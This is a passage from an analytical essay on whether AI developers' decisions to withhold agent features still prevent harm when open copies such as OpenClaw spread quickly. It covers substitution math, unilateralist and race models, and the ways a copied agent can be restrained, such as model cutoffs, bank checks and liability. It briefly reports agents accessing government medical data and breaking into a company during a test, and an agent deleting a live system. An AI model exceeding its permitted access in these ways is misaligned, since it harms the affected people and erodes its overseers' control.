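If the company releases the feature now, its users suffer 100 incidents a month, such as unwanted purchases. If it waits 12 months, there are no incidents until a copy appears after a lag of L months. A fraction s of the would-be users (the substitution share) then turn to the copy, and each has r times as many incidents as with the original. The year's total is

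100 × s × r × (12 − L)

| Company's choice | Lag | Share who switch (s) | Relative harm (r) | Incidents in the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | – | – | – | 1,200 |
| Wait | 4 months | 0.2 | 2 | 320 |
| Wait | 3 days | 0.2 | 2 | about 476 |
| Wait | 3 days | 0.6 | 2 | about 1,428 |

Cutting the copying lag from four months to three days adds only 156 incidents, and waiting still prevents most of the harm. Tripling the share of people who switch triples total incidents and makes waiting worse than releasing. The speed of copying alone is therefore a poor guide to whether restraint works.

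Waiting increases harm when s × r is greater than 12 / (12 − L), where s is the share of would-be users who switch to a copy, r is how harmful the copy is relative to the original, and L is the number of months before the copy is available. If a copy is available immediately and is twice as harmful, waiting increases harm only if more than half of the would-be users switch to it. If the same copy arrives four months later, more than three quarters must switch.

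The time it takes others to copy a product matters much more when its developer delays release only briefly. OpenAI held GPT-6 Astra back for about four weeks. If an open equivalent takes four months to arrive, no user can switch to it during a delay that short. But copies of a feature that needs only a new harness can appear within four weeks.

### How many people switch, and to what

OpenClaw and Muse give a rough idea of the substitution share. Muse attracted about three times as many people as OpenClaw, so if every OpenClaw user would have chosen Muse had it existed, the share would be about a third. The true figure was probably lower, since some people would have chosen OpenClaw anyway and Muse's total covered only the United States and Canada. If a third of users switched to a copy immediately, the copy would have to be about three times as harmful per user as the original for waiting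 to increase total harm.

Some copies may be harmful enough to make holding back a product backfire. If incidents per user rose fivefold, as the success rate of attacks did in PromptArmor's comparison of Kimi K3.1 Pro with Claude Fable 5.2, waiting would backfire once 20% of users switched to the copy. A missing approval prompt may matter far less, because people approve most prompts anyway. If its absence raised the risk by only a tenth, 91% of users would have to switch before waiting backfired. The argument that holding back is futile is therefore strongest for a developer whose agent is much safer than any copy, but that developer also has the least reason to hold it back.

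Users can also switch to another company's product. Suppose that 60% go to a rival whose agent is as safe as the original, and 5% go to an open copy that is five times as harmful. If both are available from the start, the total is

1,200 × (0.60 × 1 + 0.05 × 5) = 1,020

The company has prevented 15% of the incidents and lost about two thirds of its customers for a year. This version of the futility argument is more realistic for a company with several strong competitors, such as OpenAI, than one in which everybody installs open-source software.

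Most ordinary customers won't open a terminal to install an agent, but someone planning a fraud probably will. The share of criminals who switch to a copy may therefore be close to 100%. If all of them switch and the copy is as useful to them as the original, holding a feature back prevents a third of the year's criminal harm when the copy takes four months to appear, and less than 1% when it takes three days. Holding a feature back can therefore prevent many accidents even when copies appear quickly, but it mainly delays deliberate misuse.

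### Copies that need an original

So far we have assumed that a copy will appear whatever the company does. But if developers would build the copy only because they had seen the original, holding back prevents the harm from both products.

Hugging Face could copy Deep Research only because OpenAI had launched it. In its announcement, Hugging Face praised the product but complained that it was "closed, as usual", and said this was why the team had given itself 24 hours to replicate it. The company wanted to make the technology accessible to everyone, according to The Decoder's *Hugging Face works to replicate OpenAI's Deep Research capabilities*.

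Other research agents, such as *gpt-researcher* and Jina AI's, did not depend on OpenAI's launch of Deep Research. Google's earlier launch of its own Deep Research did not set off copying. OpenAI's launch probably made some copies appear sooner and drew attention to them, but open research agents would have existed without it.

OpenClaw is stronger evidence for the argument that holding back is futile. Steinberger built it because no such product existed, so a company would not have prevented it by keeping its own always-on agent secret.

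Developers may also copy something that a company has announced but not released. Two students replicated GPT-2 while OpenAI was still withholding the full model. To avoid prompting copies, a company may have to keep an unreleased feature secret.

Even a modest chance that no copy will appear strengthens the case for waiting. In the worst row of the table, waiting led to 1,428 incidents. If there is only a 50% chance that somebody builds the copy without seeing the original, the expected number falls to 714. Waiting is better than releasing unless that chance is at least 84%. It was probably higher than 84% for always-on agents, but could be much lower for a less obvious feature.

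### What the calculation leaves out

The most important omission is the feature's benefits. An agent that shops unsupervised saves people time and could be especially useful to someone who finds websites difficult to use, so a company that waits a year to release one denies people that help in the meantime.

Suppose a month of use by all the would-be users does as much good as some number of incidents do harm. Without copies, waiting is right when that number is below 100. In the four-month example, waiting prevents 880 incidents. A fifth of the users have the copy for eight months, so the would-be users as a whole lose the equivalent of 10.4 months of full use. The threshold falls to 880 divided by 10.4, or about 85. With a three-day lag, it is about 75. Copying weakens the case for waiting in both examples, but the decision still depends mainly on whether the feature does more good than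 harm.

The calculation also covers only one year. If the company uses that year to halve the number of incidents after launch, waiting eventually prevents more incidents than it adds, even in the worst case in the table. In that case, waiting adds 228 incidents in the first year, and the safer product makes up for them in under five months. But the halving has to come from improvements that the company couldn't have made just as quickly with the product on sale.

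Finally, the company doesn't have to fix the length of the delay in advance. The writer Scott Alexander has criticised campaigns that mainly ask AI companies to stop unilaterally and raise awareness. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replies that a company could stop capability research, move the staff to alignment and product work, and resume if nobody follows. In the worst case above, a company that ended its delay after three months would have caused 48 extra incidents instead of 228. Irving admits that conditional pauses aren't necessarily easier to arrange, because a company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals. They also suit competition with other companies better than competition with volunteers, because a company can watch whether OpenAI follows its example but can't expect every open-source developer to do so.

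### When many people can each decide to release

In 1859 many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner, thought a few would do little harm and had a dozen or two sent from England. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this example to illustrate how the most optimistic member of a group decides for everyone when any member can act alone.

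Suppose that releasing a certain agent would do more harm than good, and that each of N developers has a probability p of wrongly thinking the opposite. The chance that at least one of them releases it is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If 20 developers each have an independent 5% chance of releasing, the chance that at least one does is 64%. If one of them firmly decides not to release, that chance falls only to 62%, which illustrates the argument that holding back is futile. But the same calculation can make one developer's restraint look important. If that developer had been 90% likely to release, the group's chance would have been 96%, and holding back would have cut it by 34 points.

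When copying costs little, more developers can do it, so N rises. If a thousand developers are each only 0.1% likely to release an agent, the chance that at least one of them does is about the same as for the 20 developers above.

Bostrom and colleagues derive p from errors of judgement. Each person's estimate of the value is the true value plus an unbiased random error. If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, each person has about a 16% chance of estimating that the value is positive. With four people, the chance that at least one acts is about 50%.

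Their remedy is a "principle of conformity", which says that people who could act alone should become more reluctant to do so, until the group is no more likely to act than it should be. They can share information, take a vote, or act only if the expected benefit is well above zero. In one version of the model, a person deciding alone should act on any positive estimate of the benefit, but each of four people should wait for an estimate above 1.

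The model assumes that people judge independently, care only about the common good, and would produce the same result whoever acted. Copying conflicts with all three assumptions. Developers watch one another, so one launch makes the next more likely. If all 20 had relied on the same evidence and reached the same judgement, the chance of a release would be 5% instead of 64%. Companies also profit from launches, so they may release something even when they correctly expect it to harm the public.

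The least realistic assumption for agents is that it doesn't matter who acts. Muse, for example, has much stricter default limits than OpenClaw. The harm an agent does also depends on how many people install it, whereas a few rabbits were enough to overrun large parts of Australia. The 64% is therefore the chance that someone releases the agent, and doesn't measure how many people will use it or how safe it will be.

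Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that much of what people now regard as progress came from individuals who defied their peers, and that it isn't clear history would have gone better if everyone had followed the principle of conformity. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession in its case for acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have been too hostile to independent action for other reasons.

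For agents, the answer may depend on whether the developer can reverse the decision, because acting alone is riskier when it can't be undone. A company can switch off an agent it hosts, but nobody can recall published code. Under the principle, someone who publishes an open agent should therefore be more cautious than a company that hosts one.

### A race in which the winner gets copied

Companies might also release agents early because they fear losing a race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams that compete to build the first powerful AI and can go faster by neglecting safety.

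Each team has a random ability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and when e is 1, it considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

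A team that cuts its safety slightly is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. In equilibrium, these two effects balance and no team gains by changing its choice. If there are n teams and none knows anyone's ability, including its own, the risk of disaster is

1 − μ / (e × n)

or zero if μ is at least e × n. With μ and e both equal to 1, the risk is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Knowledge makes things worse. If the two teams know their own abilities, or everyone's, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, because a team that knows it is weak or closely matched has a reason to take chances. Public demonstrations and benchmark scores give companies much of this knowledge.

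Armstrong and colleagues assume that the number of teams is fixed and that only the winner's safety counts. Neither assumption holds if others can copy the winning product. A careless team may copy a careful winner's product, so a safe first release doesn't ensure that the copies are safe.

But a company also gains less by rushing to be first if a rival can have much the same agent within weeks. In the formula, this would have a similar effect to reducing e. Halving e lowers the risk for five teams from 80% to 60%. If easy copying also doubled the number of teams to ten, the risk would return to 80%. We can't tell from the model which effect is larger for real agents, but it suggests that copying doesn't always make companies more reckless.

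### Using the delay to prepare

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, former OpenAI board member Helen Toner gives a different reason to value a temporary delay. She considers how to stop criminals and terrorists from using AI for hacking or biological weapons. The first system with a dangerous ability may be extremely expensive to build, but the cost of matching it then falls quickly. Something that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a gaming computer a couple of years later. Toner compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a nuclear weapon kept shrinking, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land.

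Toner proposes treating the gap between the leading models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a limited time in which society knows what is coming and can prepare. The delay is useful even though everyone expects it to end, because power grid operators could use it to improve their security, software companies could build the newest models into their defences, and governments could stockpile protective equipment.

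*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that limiting access becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks beneficial uses along with harmful ones. The International Center for Law & Economics expects the defence against AI misuse to look more like cybersecurity or fraud prevention than like arms control.

A buffer of about four months, the recent average lag for open-weight models, is enough for some of these tasks. Companies can repair known flaws in important software in that time, and Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to let them do so. But four months is too short to retrain the staff of every water company. Toner admits that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very quickly, and doubts that this approach would work against AI systems that escape human control.

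Others can copy a new harness feature in days, so there is almost no buffer after launch. The useful time is before launch, when only the company knows what its agent can do. For example, if banks had several months' notice of agents that can make payments on their own, they could adjust their fraud checks. But a public warning would also show copiers what to build, so the company might do better to inform the banks privately first.

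### Setting an example

A company that holds back may also influence what others consider acceptable. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. Bostrom and colleagues report that the moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, which produced broadly accepted guidelines. This example supports the argument only indirectly, because the scientists acted by agreement and a company holding back would be acting alone.

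A closer example is Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, which contained its promise to pause. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that frameworks of this kind have since served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic later dropped the promise, but by then its voluntary policy had helped shape rules that bind its competitors.

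Anthropic's current policy also allows one company's precautions to spread to another. If a competitor adopts a significantly better protection against severe risks, and Anthropic could do the same at a similar cost, Anthropic promises "a significant effort" to match it. Weaker precautions can spread too. OpenAI can adjust its requirements after a rival's release, under a clause that drew criticism, according to Fortune (2025).

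The norm of requiring approval for payments may have survived copying. In February 2025, *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh et al., 2025) reported that technology companies had refrained from releasing agents that could buy things on their own, because such an agent could empty a bank account. A year later, OpenClaw's users could let it buy things on its own, but Muse and Dots still launched with a check on purchases. The companies may have kept the check to avoid legal claims or to satisfy card networks, so this doesn't prove that they were following one another's example.

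### "Someone else will do it"

Even if holding back changed nothing, a company could still be wrong to release a dangerous agent. People who cause harm aren't normally excused because someone else would have caused it. If 20 developers all release a dangerous agent, each can truthfully say that the other 19 would have done so anyway. If this were an excuse, nobody would be responsible for something all 20 did.

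Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that people helping to build AI that might kill everyone should stop unless they have "a damn good reason" to continue. One heading in the essay is "It’s Not the Incentives, It’s You".

The prediction can also be wrong. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could start a chain reaction and cause a huge explosion. He at first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, it seemed likely that Germany was working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues and, in Bostrom and colleagues' account, set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that the German threat had been smaller than it seemed. A developer that releases an agent because it expects a rival to do so may likewise overestimate the rival and start a race itself.

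This reply answers the claim that holding back makes no difference, but it is less convincing when holding back would make things worse. If a company expects many of its customers to switch to an agent that attackers can hijack far more easily, it has to consider what will happen to them, even though another developer wrote the code. Instead of holding back, it could sell a limited version of its own agent, as OpenAI does by requiring users to approve purchases.

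### The case for letting copies spread

Copies can undermine another developer's safety policy, but supporters of open AI see them as a benefit in themselves. Hugging Face's copy of Deep Research, for example, let anyone use and study a research agent without paying for OpenAI's most expensive subscription.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, argues that open AI also serves people the large companies neglect. A broadcaster in New Zealand is building speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. Farmers in East Africa can photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs offline on their phone. These are good arguments for open models, but none of the projects copies a feature that a company held back for safety.

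Mozilla's second argument is that one company could come to control access to AI, the same danger its founders saw on the web. If nobody could copy agents, a few companies would decide what everyone's agent may do, and outsiders would find it hard to tell a safety measure from a commercial one. For instance, a company might block its agent from a rival's shop and call the shop unsafe.

People have used this argument to justify publishing far more dangerous things. In the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked. Bostrom and colleagues recount that staff at the magazine The Progressive worked it out and published it because they thought secrecy let a small elite set nuclear policy without public scrutiny. The staff accepted that this might help other countries build the bomb. The value of openness therefore depends on what is published. The case for it is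 strong for a research agent, whose mistakes mostly affect its own users, and much weaker for an agent that can break into other people's computers.

The paper by Mitchell and colleagues, all Hugging Face researchers, dates from February 2025, the same month the company copied Deep Research. The four researchers distinguish five levels of autonomy. At the lowest, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the highest, the model writes and runs new code. After comparing benefits and risks for values such as privacy, safety and efficiency, they found "no clear benefit" in full autonomy and many foreseeable harms. They recommend agents that leave people some control.

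It is consistent to want agents to be open but not fully autonomous. Still, the copy of Deep Research came close to what Mitchell and colleagues opposed, since its manager acted by writing and running code. They define a fully autonomous agent as one that writes and runs code "beyond predefined constraints", and the copy had constraints. In the code shown in *My Notes on Open Deep Researcher*, the manager has a list of permitted software libraries and a limit of 12 steps. But the program is public, and anyone who downloads it can change both settings.

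## What besides one developer's decision can restrain copied agents?

Anyone who downloads an open-source agent can delete the limits its developers built in. But the agent still needs a model to choose its actions and somewhere to carry them out, such as a shop's website or an employer's network. Other people control many of these models and places, and the person running the agent is subject to the law.

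### Cutting off the model

A copied harness that runs on Gemini or Claude sends every step to Google or Anthropic, which can raise the price, slow the requests or refuse them. On 12 February 2026, a subscriber paying $250 a month for Google AI Ultra complained of a sudden account restriction, according to *The Agent War Gets Real* by Roko's Basilisk. Other subscribers soon reported the same. They had used their subscription logins to connect OpenClaw to Antigravity, Google's coding environment.

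VentureBeat's *Google clamps down on Antigravity malicious usage, cutting off OpenClaw users* reports Google's explanation that outside tools had used so many Gemini tokens that service suffered for everyone else. This is plausible, because flat monthly prices are designed for people who type a question and read the answer. An always-on agent doing 50 tasks a day, at 420,000 tokens each, would send 630 million tokens a month. At an illustrative $1 per million tokens, that would cost $630 a month.

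On 27 February Google restored every account it had restricted for using outside tools, but it kept the ban on them. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that Google's updated FAQ prohibits using OpenClaw, OpenCode and Claude Code with an Antigravity login and directs their users to an API key, which is billed by use.

Anthropic also restricted the use of its subscriptions in outside products. Its terms had forbidden this since February 2024, but it didn't enforce them until the cost became a problem, according to Engineer's Codex's *DevTools Summary*. OpenCode, an outside coding agent, then removed its support for Claude subscriptions, citing "anthropic legal requests". From 4 April, OpenClaw users had to pay on top of their subscriptions to run their agents on Claude (Hongkiat's *Anthropic Just Closed the OpenClaw Subscription Loophole*). Anthropic now tells developers of outside products to use API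 keys, and reserves the right to enforce this without notice (Anthropic's *Legal and compliance*).

Neither company seems to have been trying to make agents safer. Google barred Anthropic's Claude Code on the same terms as OpenClaw, although Claude Code has many more safeguards. A provider that wanted to use this power for safety would have trouble checking a harness's behaviour. It can see that the model has requested a purchase, but it can't tell whether the harness showed the user the request before carrying it out. It can more easily stop dangerous actions directly, as OpenAI does with its monitoring of GPT-6 Astra.

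Users can also switch model providers. OpenClaw works with Claude, DeepSeek and OpenAI's models, and OpenAI was courting OpenClaw users while Google and Anthropic were pushing them towards metered billing. If every proprietary provider refused to serve them, users could turn to open-weight models, as many people already do for other work. Mozilla reports that on 3 August 2026 DeepSeek overtook Google in weekly requests on OpenRouter, where Google had led for 51 weeks.

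Switching models may make the agent less safe, since OpenClaw blocks far fewer malicious commands when it runs on some open-weight models than on the best-protected models. A provider that cuts off a carelessly built harness could leave the harness's users more exposed than before.

### The decision to publish weights

The developer of an open-weight model has its one good opportunity to restrain the agents people will build on it before release. Well over a hundred companies and organisations signed Microsoft's open letter in support of open weights, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which concedes that developers cannot control weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace.

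In September 2026 an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu (Z.ai) could build complete cyber exploits by itself, about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted five months earlier. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes this in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, and adds that anyone could remove the Zhipu model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars of computing. Anthropic's restriction gave software companies five months to make repairs, but that advantage ended for everyone when Zhipu published its model.

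Chinese developers may release their models less freely. The committees report that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Such licence terms matter to companies with lawyers but would hardly deter criminals, and people would still have the weights they already hold under either change.

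### Washington's debate over open models

The Trump administration reportedly revived a push to ban Chinese models after Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 in July 2026 (Uko, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*). The New York Times reported that senior officials discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers. The administration backed off for now after objections from Silicon Valley, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. A narrower executive order that the administration considered in 2025 would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches.

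The House committees argue for action by comparing Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment. Congress was warned about Huawei in 2012, but small carriers kept buying its equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The committees argue that models will be harder to remove, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. They also fear that American businesses will come to depend on Chinese developers, who can then raise prices or withdraw access. That fear is more about trade and national security than careless agents, but a restriction adopted for either reason would affect people who run fully open copies.

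Opponents answer that defenders need open models too. CNN reported that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, Hugging Face had to investigate with a Chinese open-weight model because the guardrails on closed models got in the way. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, told Axios that losing Chinese models would be a "big problem" for research (*OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026). Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* warns that a ban would invite retaliation and weaken the incentive to innovate. Although copying makes restraint difficult, the article also points out that open weights let anyone build a specialised harness, whereas the owner of a closed model will build only a few.

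Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes a ban for a different reason. In a statement Anthropic published in July, he argues that forbidding American businesses to use these models would do nothing about cyberattacks or biological weapons, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. But he rejects the open letter's assumption that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years.

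Both camps have money at stake. Many of the letter's signatories sell hosting for open models or compete with OpenAI and Anthropic. Those two companies face price pressure from the Chinese developers. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying for limits on Chinese open models, even though OpenAI had signed the letter. Amodei's statement is consistent with this lobbying, since a company can oppose a ban and still want narrower limits.

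The White House's framework for reviewing advanced models, finished in early August, covers only closed models, which companies submit voluntarily. It states that it does not restrict open models after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Tech Brew suggests one reason to leave out open models is that a safety review means little if anyone can download the model and remove the safeguards. That objection is stronger against testing the safeguards than against testing what the model can do without them, which would help the developer decide whether to publish it at all. Amodei wants mandatory tests of this kind for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and admits that they would have to include China to be effective.

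By mid-October the US government hadn't added any Chinese developers to its trade blacklist over distillation, and relied instead on procurement bans and companies' technical defences (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). Zhipu was already on the blacklist, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. The House committees published their report on 20 November.

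If the United States adopted a ban, it would mainly affect copies that run on rented servers. Cloud companies would have to stop hosting the models, and a business that relied on a hosted copy would have to find an alternative. A person who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them. Uko's report describes an outright ban as nearly impossible to enforce for this reason.

Limits on computing power affect models that developers haven't trained yet. In November the Commerce Department introduced a rule aimed at methods Chinese developers have long relied on, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future*. EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI* (2026) reports that the restrictions cover some advanced computing outside China. Z.ai's GLM-5.5, expected in November, may not appear until 2027, and the gap between Moonshot's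 releases could grow from six months to 12 or more.

Less frequent open-model releases could substantially affect copied agents. Open models fall further behind proprietary ones until the next open release, so if the leading open developer released a model every 12 months instead of every six, the average lag would grow by about three months. The effect would be smaller if another open developer, such as Amazon or Mistral, filled the gap, and less frequent releases would not slow the copying of harnesses.

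### Amazon and Perplexity's shopping agent

An online shop can keep out any agent it can recognise, whatever model the agent runs on. Amazon tried to keep out the assistant in Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Comet is a commercial product, but the dispute matters to anyone whose agent works through an ordinary browser.

Before Comet's release in 2025, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's agents could not use the Amazon store. Comet's user-agent string, the short label a browser sends to identify itself to a website, did not reveal the assistant, so Amazon could not use the label to block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and in March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant off Amazon's site.

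The appeals court cancelled that order on 4 August. Its reasoning, set out by Smith (2026) in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, depends on how the assistant works. When a user asks for a product, the assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and the court held that the assistant is a tool, not a person. The user had therefore accessed Amazon, and Perplexity probably had not.

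The judges also worried that, under Amazon's reading of an anti-hacking law, Perplexity's customers might be guilty of helping it break that law merely because they had asked a browser to do their shopping. In September the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block the assistant, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

This ruling concerned a temporary order, and the judges limited it to the facts before them. They did not decide whether the outcome would change if a company had more control over its agent, or whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws. The law firm Ropes & Gray concludes in *Tool or Intruder* (2026) that an agent might be treated differently if its developer's servers contact a website directly. Under that distinction, an open-source agent running on the user's own machine is at less legal risk, and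 its developer may not use any servers to run it.

Amazon can still set terms of service for its customers. Ropes & Gray notes that hiQ, a company that collected data from LinkedIn, won an important ruling under the same anti-hacking law but later lost on breach of contract. It accepted a judgment that included $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban. With an open agent, Amazon would most obviously enforce its contract against the customer. It is unlikely to sue thousands of shoppers, but it could close their accounts, and most people would give up the agent to keep their account.

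### Proposals to identify agents

Contracts and blocks are of little use if a shop can't tell an agent from a person. A user-agent string is plain text, so a copied agent can send the same one as an ordinary browser. Websites can also look for unusually fast or regular behaviour and limit the number of requests, but an agent that clicks at human speed may escape notice.

Alan Chan, Noam Kolt and colleagues proposed a more informative label in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024). Each running instance of an AI system would have its own identifier, which others could use to check, for example, whether the system has a safety certificate and whom to contact if it malfunctions. If OpenClaw sent someone hundreds of unwanted messages, the recipient could find out who was able to stop it.

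Cryptography can make such a label hard to forge. The agent's operator keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public one. The agent signs each request with the secret key, and the website uses the public key to check the signature. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already signs its requests this way, so a shop can admit it and turn away an impostor that claims the same name.

A signature proves that an agent is the one it claims to be, but an unsigned agent can pass for a person. To exclude unsigned agents, a website would have to make visitors prove that they are human, which would be a nuisance and could take away their anonymity. Identification therefore works best where it gives agents a benefit, such as access to a faster checkout.

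Requiring every agent to identify itself also gives websites power over their competitors. Amazon launched its own AI agents in 2025, so it had a commercial reason to keep Perplexity's out, besides the security risks it described to the court. The court found Amazon's evidence of those risks limited and thought blocking Perplexity's assistant would reduce consumers' choice. The rule would be easier to defend if shops also had to admit agents that met a published standard.

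### Banks, app stores and employers

Payment companies are better placed than shops to restrain copied agents, because they can ask the customer directly. European rules already require banks to verify the customer by two independent means for most online card payments, often through an app on the customer's phone. If someone gives OpenClaw a card number and deletes its approval step, the bank may still ask the customer to approve the payment. The bank's check is much like the one OpenAI put into ChatGPT Wallet, except that an open-source developer can't remove it.

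The rules exempt many small payments from the bank's check. The check also fails if the agent can complete it for the user, for example by reading a code sent to the same computer. A customer who receives ten requests a day may approve them all by reflex, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands.

App stores have less influence. Apple or Google can reject an agent that a developer submits as a phone app, but people install OpenClaw on their own computers and talk to it through a messaging app they already have.

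Employers can forbid an agent, as LangChain did with OpenClaw, but employees can easily ignore a ban. Restricting what each account can do is more reliable, because an agent that uses an employee's login gets only that employee's permissions, whatever software it runs on.

Permissions restrain an agent only if the employer sets them correctly. According to a Financial Times report cited by Axios, a person at Amazon's cloud business misconfigured an agent's permissions, and the agent deleted and recreated a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. Amazon was using its own agent and had many experts on staff. A small business that lets a copied agent use its owner's account has much less protection.

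### Liability for what an agent does

The law can also give people a reason to limit their own agents. Brooke Johnson, chief legal officer of the software company Ivanti, told Axios that companies will be responsible for their agents' actions just as they are for their employees'. The Amazon ruling suggests something similar for individuals. If an agent is a tool, its user is the one who acts, and may find it hard to blame the software.

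Liability deters people only if victims can find them and they can pay. Let H be the harm, A what the agent's user can afford, and q the chance that the victim identifies the user and wins. The payment the user should expect is

q × min(H, A)

Suppose an agent causes $50,000 of damage, its user can afford to pay $10,000, and the victim has a 20% chance of winning a lawsuit. The expected payment is $2,000, or 4% of the harm. A large company that hosts its agents is easy to find and can pay in full, so liability gives it a much stronger reason to add safeguards. Because the operators most likely to be careless are also the hardest to sue, liability may widen the gap in safeguards between proprietary agents and copies.

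Suing the developer of a free agent is harder still. OpenClaw's MIT licence disclaims liability. New European product liability rules, which apply from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product but exempt free and open-source software that developers supply outside a commercial activity. A company that builds the same code into something it sells is not exempt, so the rules would apply to a business selling a service based on OpenClaw but probably not to a volunteer who improves it.

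Similarly, the EU's AI Act generally exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk, prohibited, or subject to its transparency rules. An open agent that screens job applicants is high-risk, for example, and one that talks to people may have to disclose that it is an AI. Developers of open-weight models are excused from some paperwork unless their model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

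The Act also places duties on those who use AI systems, unless the use is personal and non-professional. Someone who runs OpenClaw at home to do the shopping therefore has few obligations under the Act, while a business that uses the same program to choose whom to hire has many, and regulators can find the business.

### The Paris Call

International agreements could in principle remove the worry that restraint only benefits competitors. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk.

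The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. China's absence matters most for copied agents, because seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August were Chinese-built with open weights, by Mozilla's count. Meta's absence matters more for ordinary consumers, many of whom use Muse. The shared alerts could still help people who run copies if the signatories make them public, since an attack that works on one company's agent may well work on OpenClaw.

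### Who should decide on a release?

When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, Jackson praised the decision but called it "negligent and naive" to rely on a private company to make it. Jackson argued that OpenAI had not earned such trust, because it had repeatedly failed to secure its models internally and had seemingly taken weeks to tell officials that its agents had accessed Australian government medical data. Jackson also argued that any company in OpenAI's position has strong financial reasons to release a model too early. Jackson wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough.

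A public decision that applied to every company would also make restraint easier, because careful companies would no longer lose customers to less careful ones.

The American government tried restricting access to AI models in June 2026, and it went badly. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreigner could use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. According to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026), Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer worldwide. The White House also asked OpenAI to delay the wide release of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI then released in stages. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objected that restricting access to America's best models put the country's lead at risk (Axios,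 *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026).

These interventions showed that a government can stop a hosted model almost overnight. But they applied only to American companies that monitor their users and can withdraw a product, while anyone could still download Chinese weights. The White House did not plan to publish the framework that followed in August, so outsiders will struggle to judge whether its reviews are any better than a company's own. Jackson's criticism of companies is convincing, but secret government decisions that cover only closed models address little of it.

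### Which limits reach a fully open copy?

The table compares how well each limit works once a copy is available.

| Limit | Copy on a proprietary model | Fully open copy |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider's rules | Strong until the user switches models | None |
| Ban on open models | Little direct effect | Affects businesses and hosts, but not weights people already have |
| Limits on computing power | Little direct effect | Delays better models, but leaves existing ones alone |
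| Websites and shops | Moderate, if they can recognise the agent | The same |
| Banks' payment checks | Strong for larger payments | The same |
| Employers' permissions | Strong on work accounts, if set correctly | The same |
| Liability | Strong for businesses, weak for individuals | Similar, but without a provider's records as evidence |
| Paris Call | Weak | Very weak |

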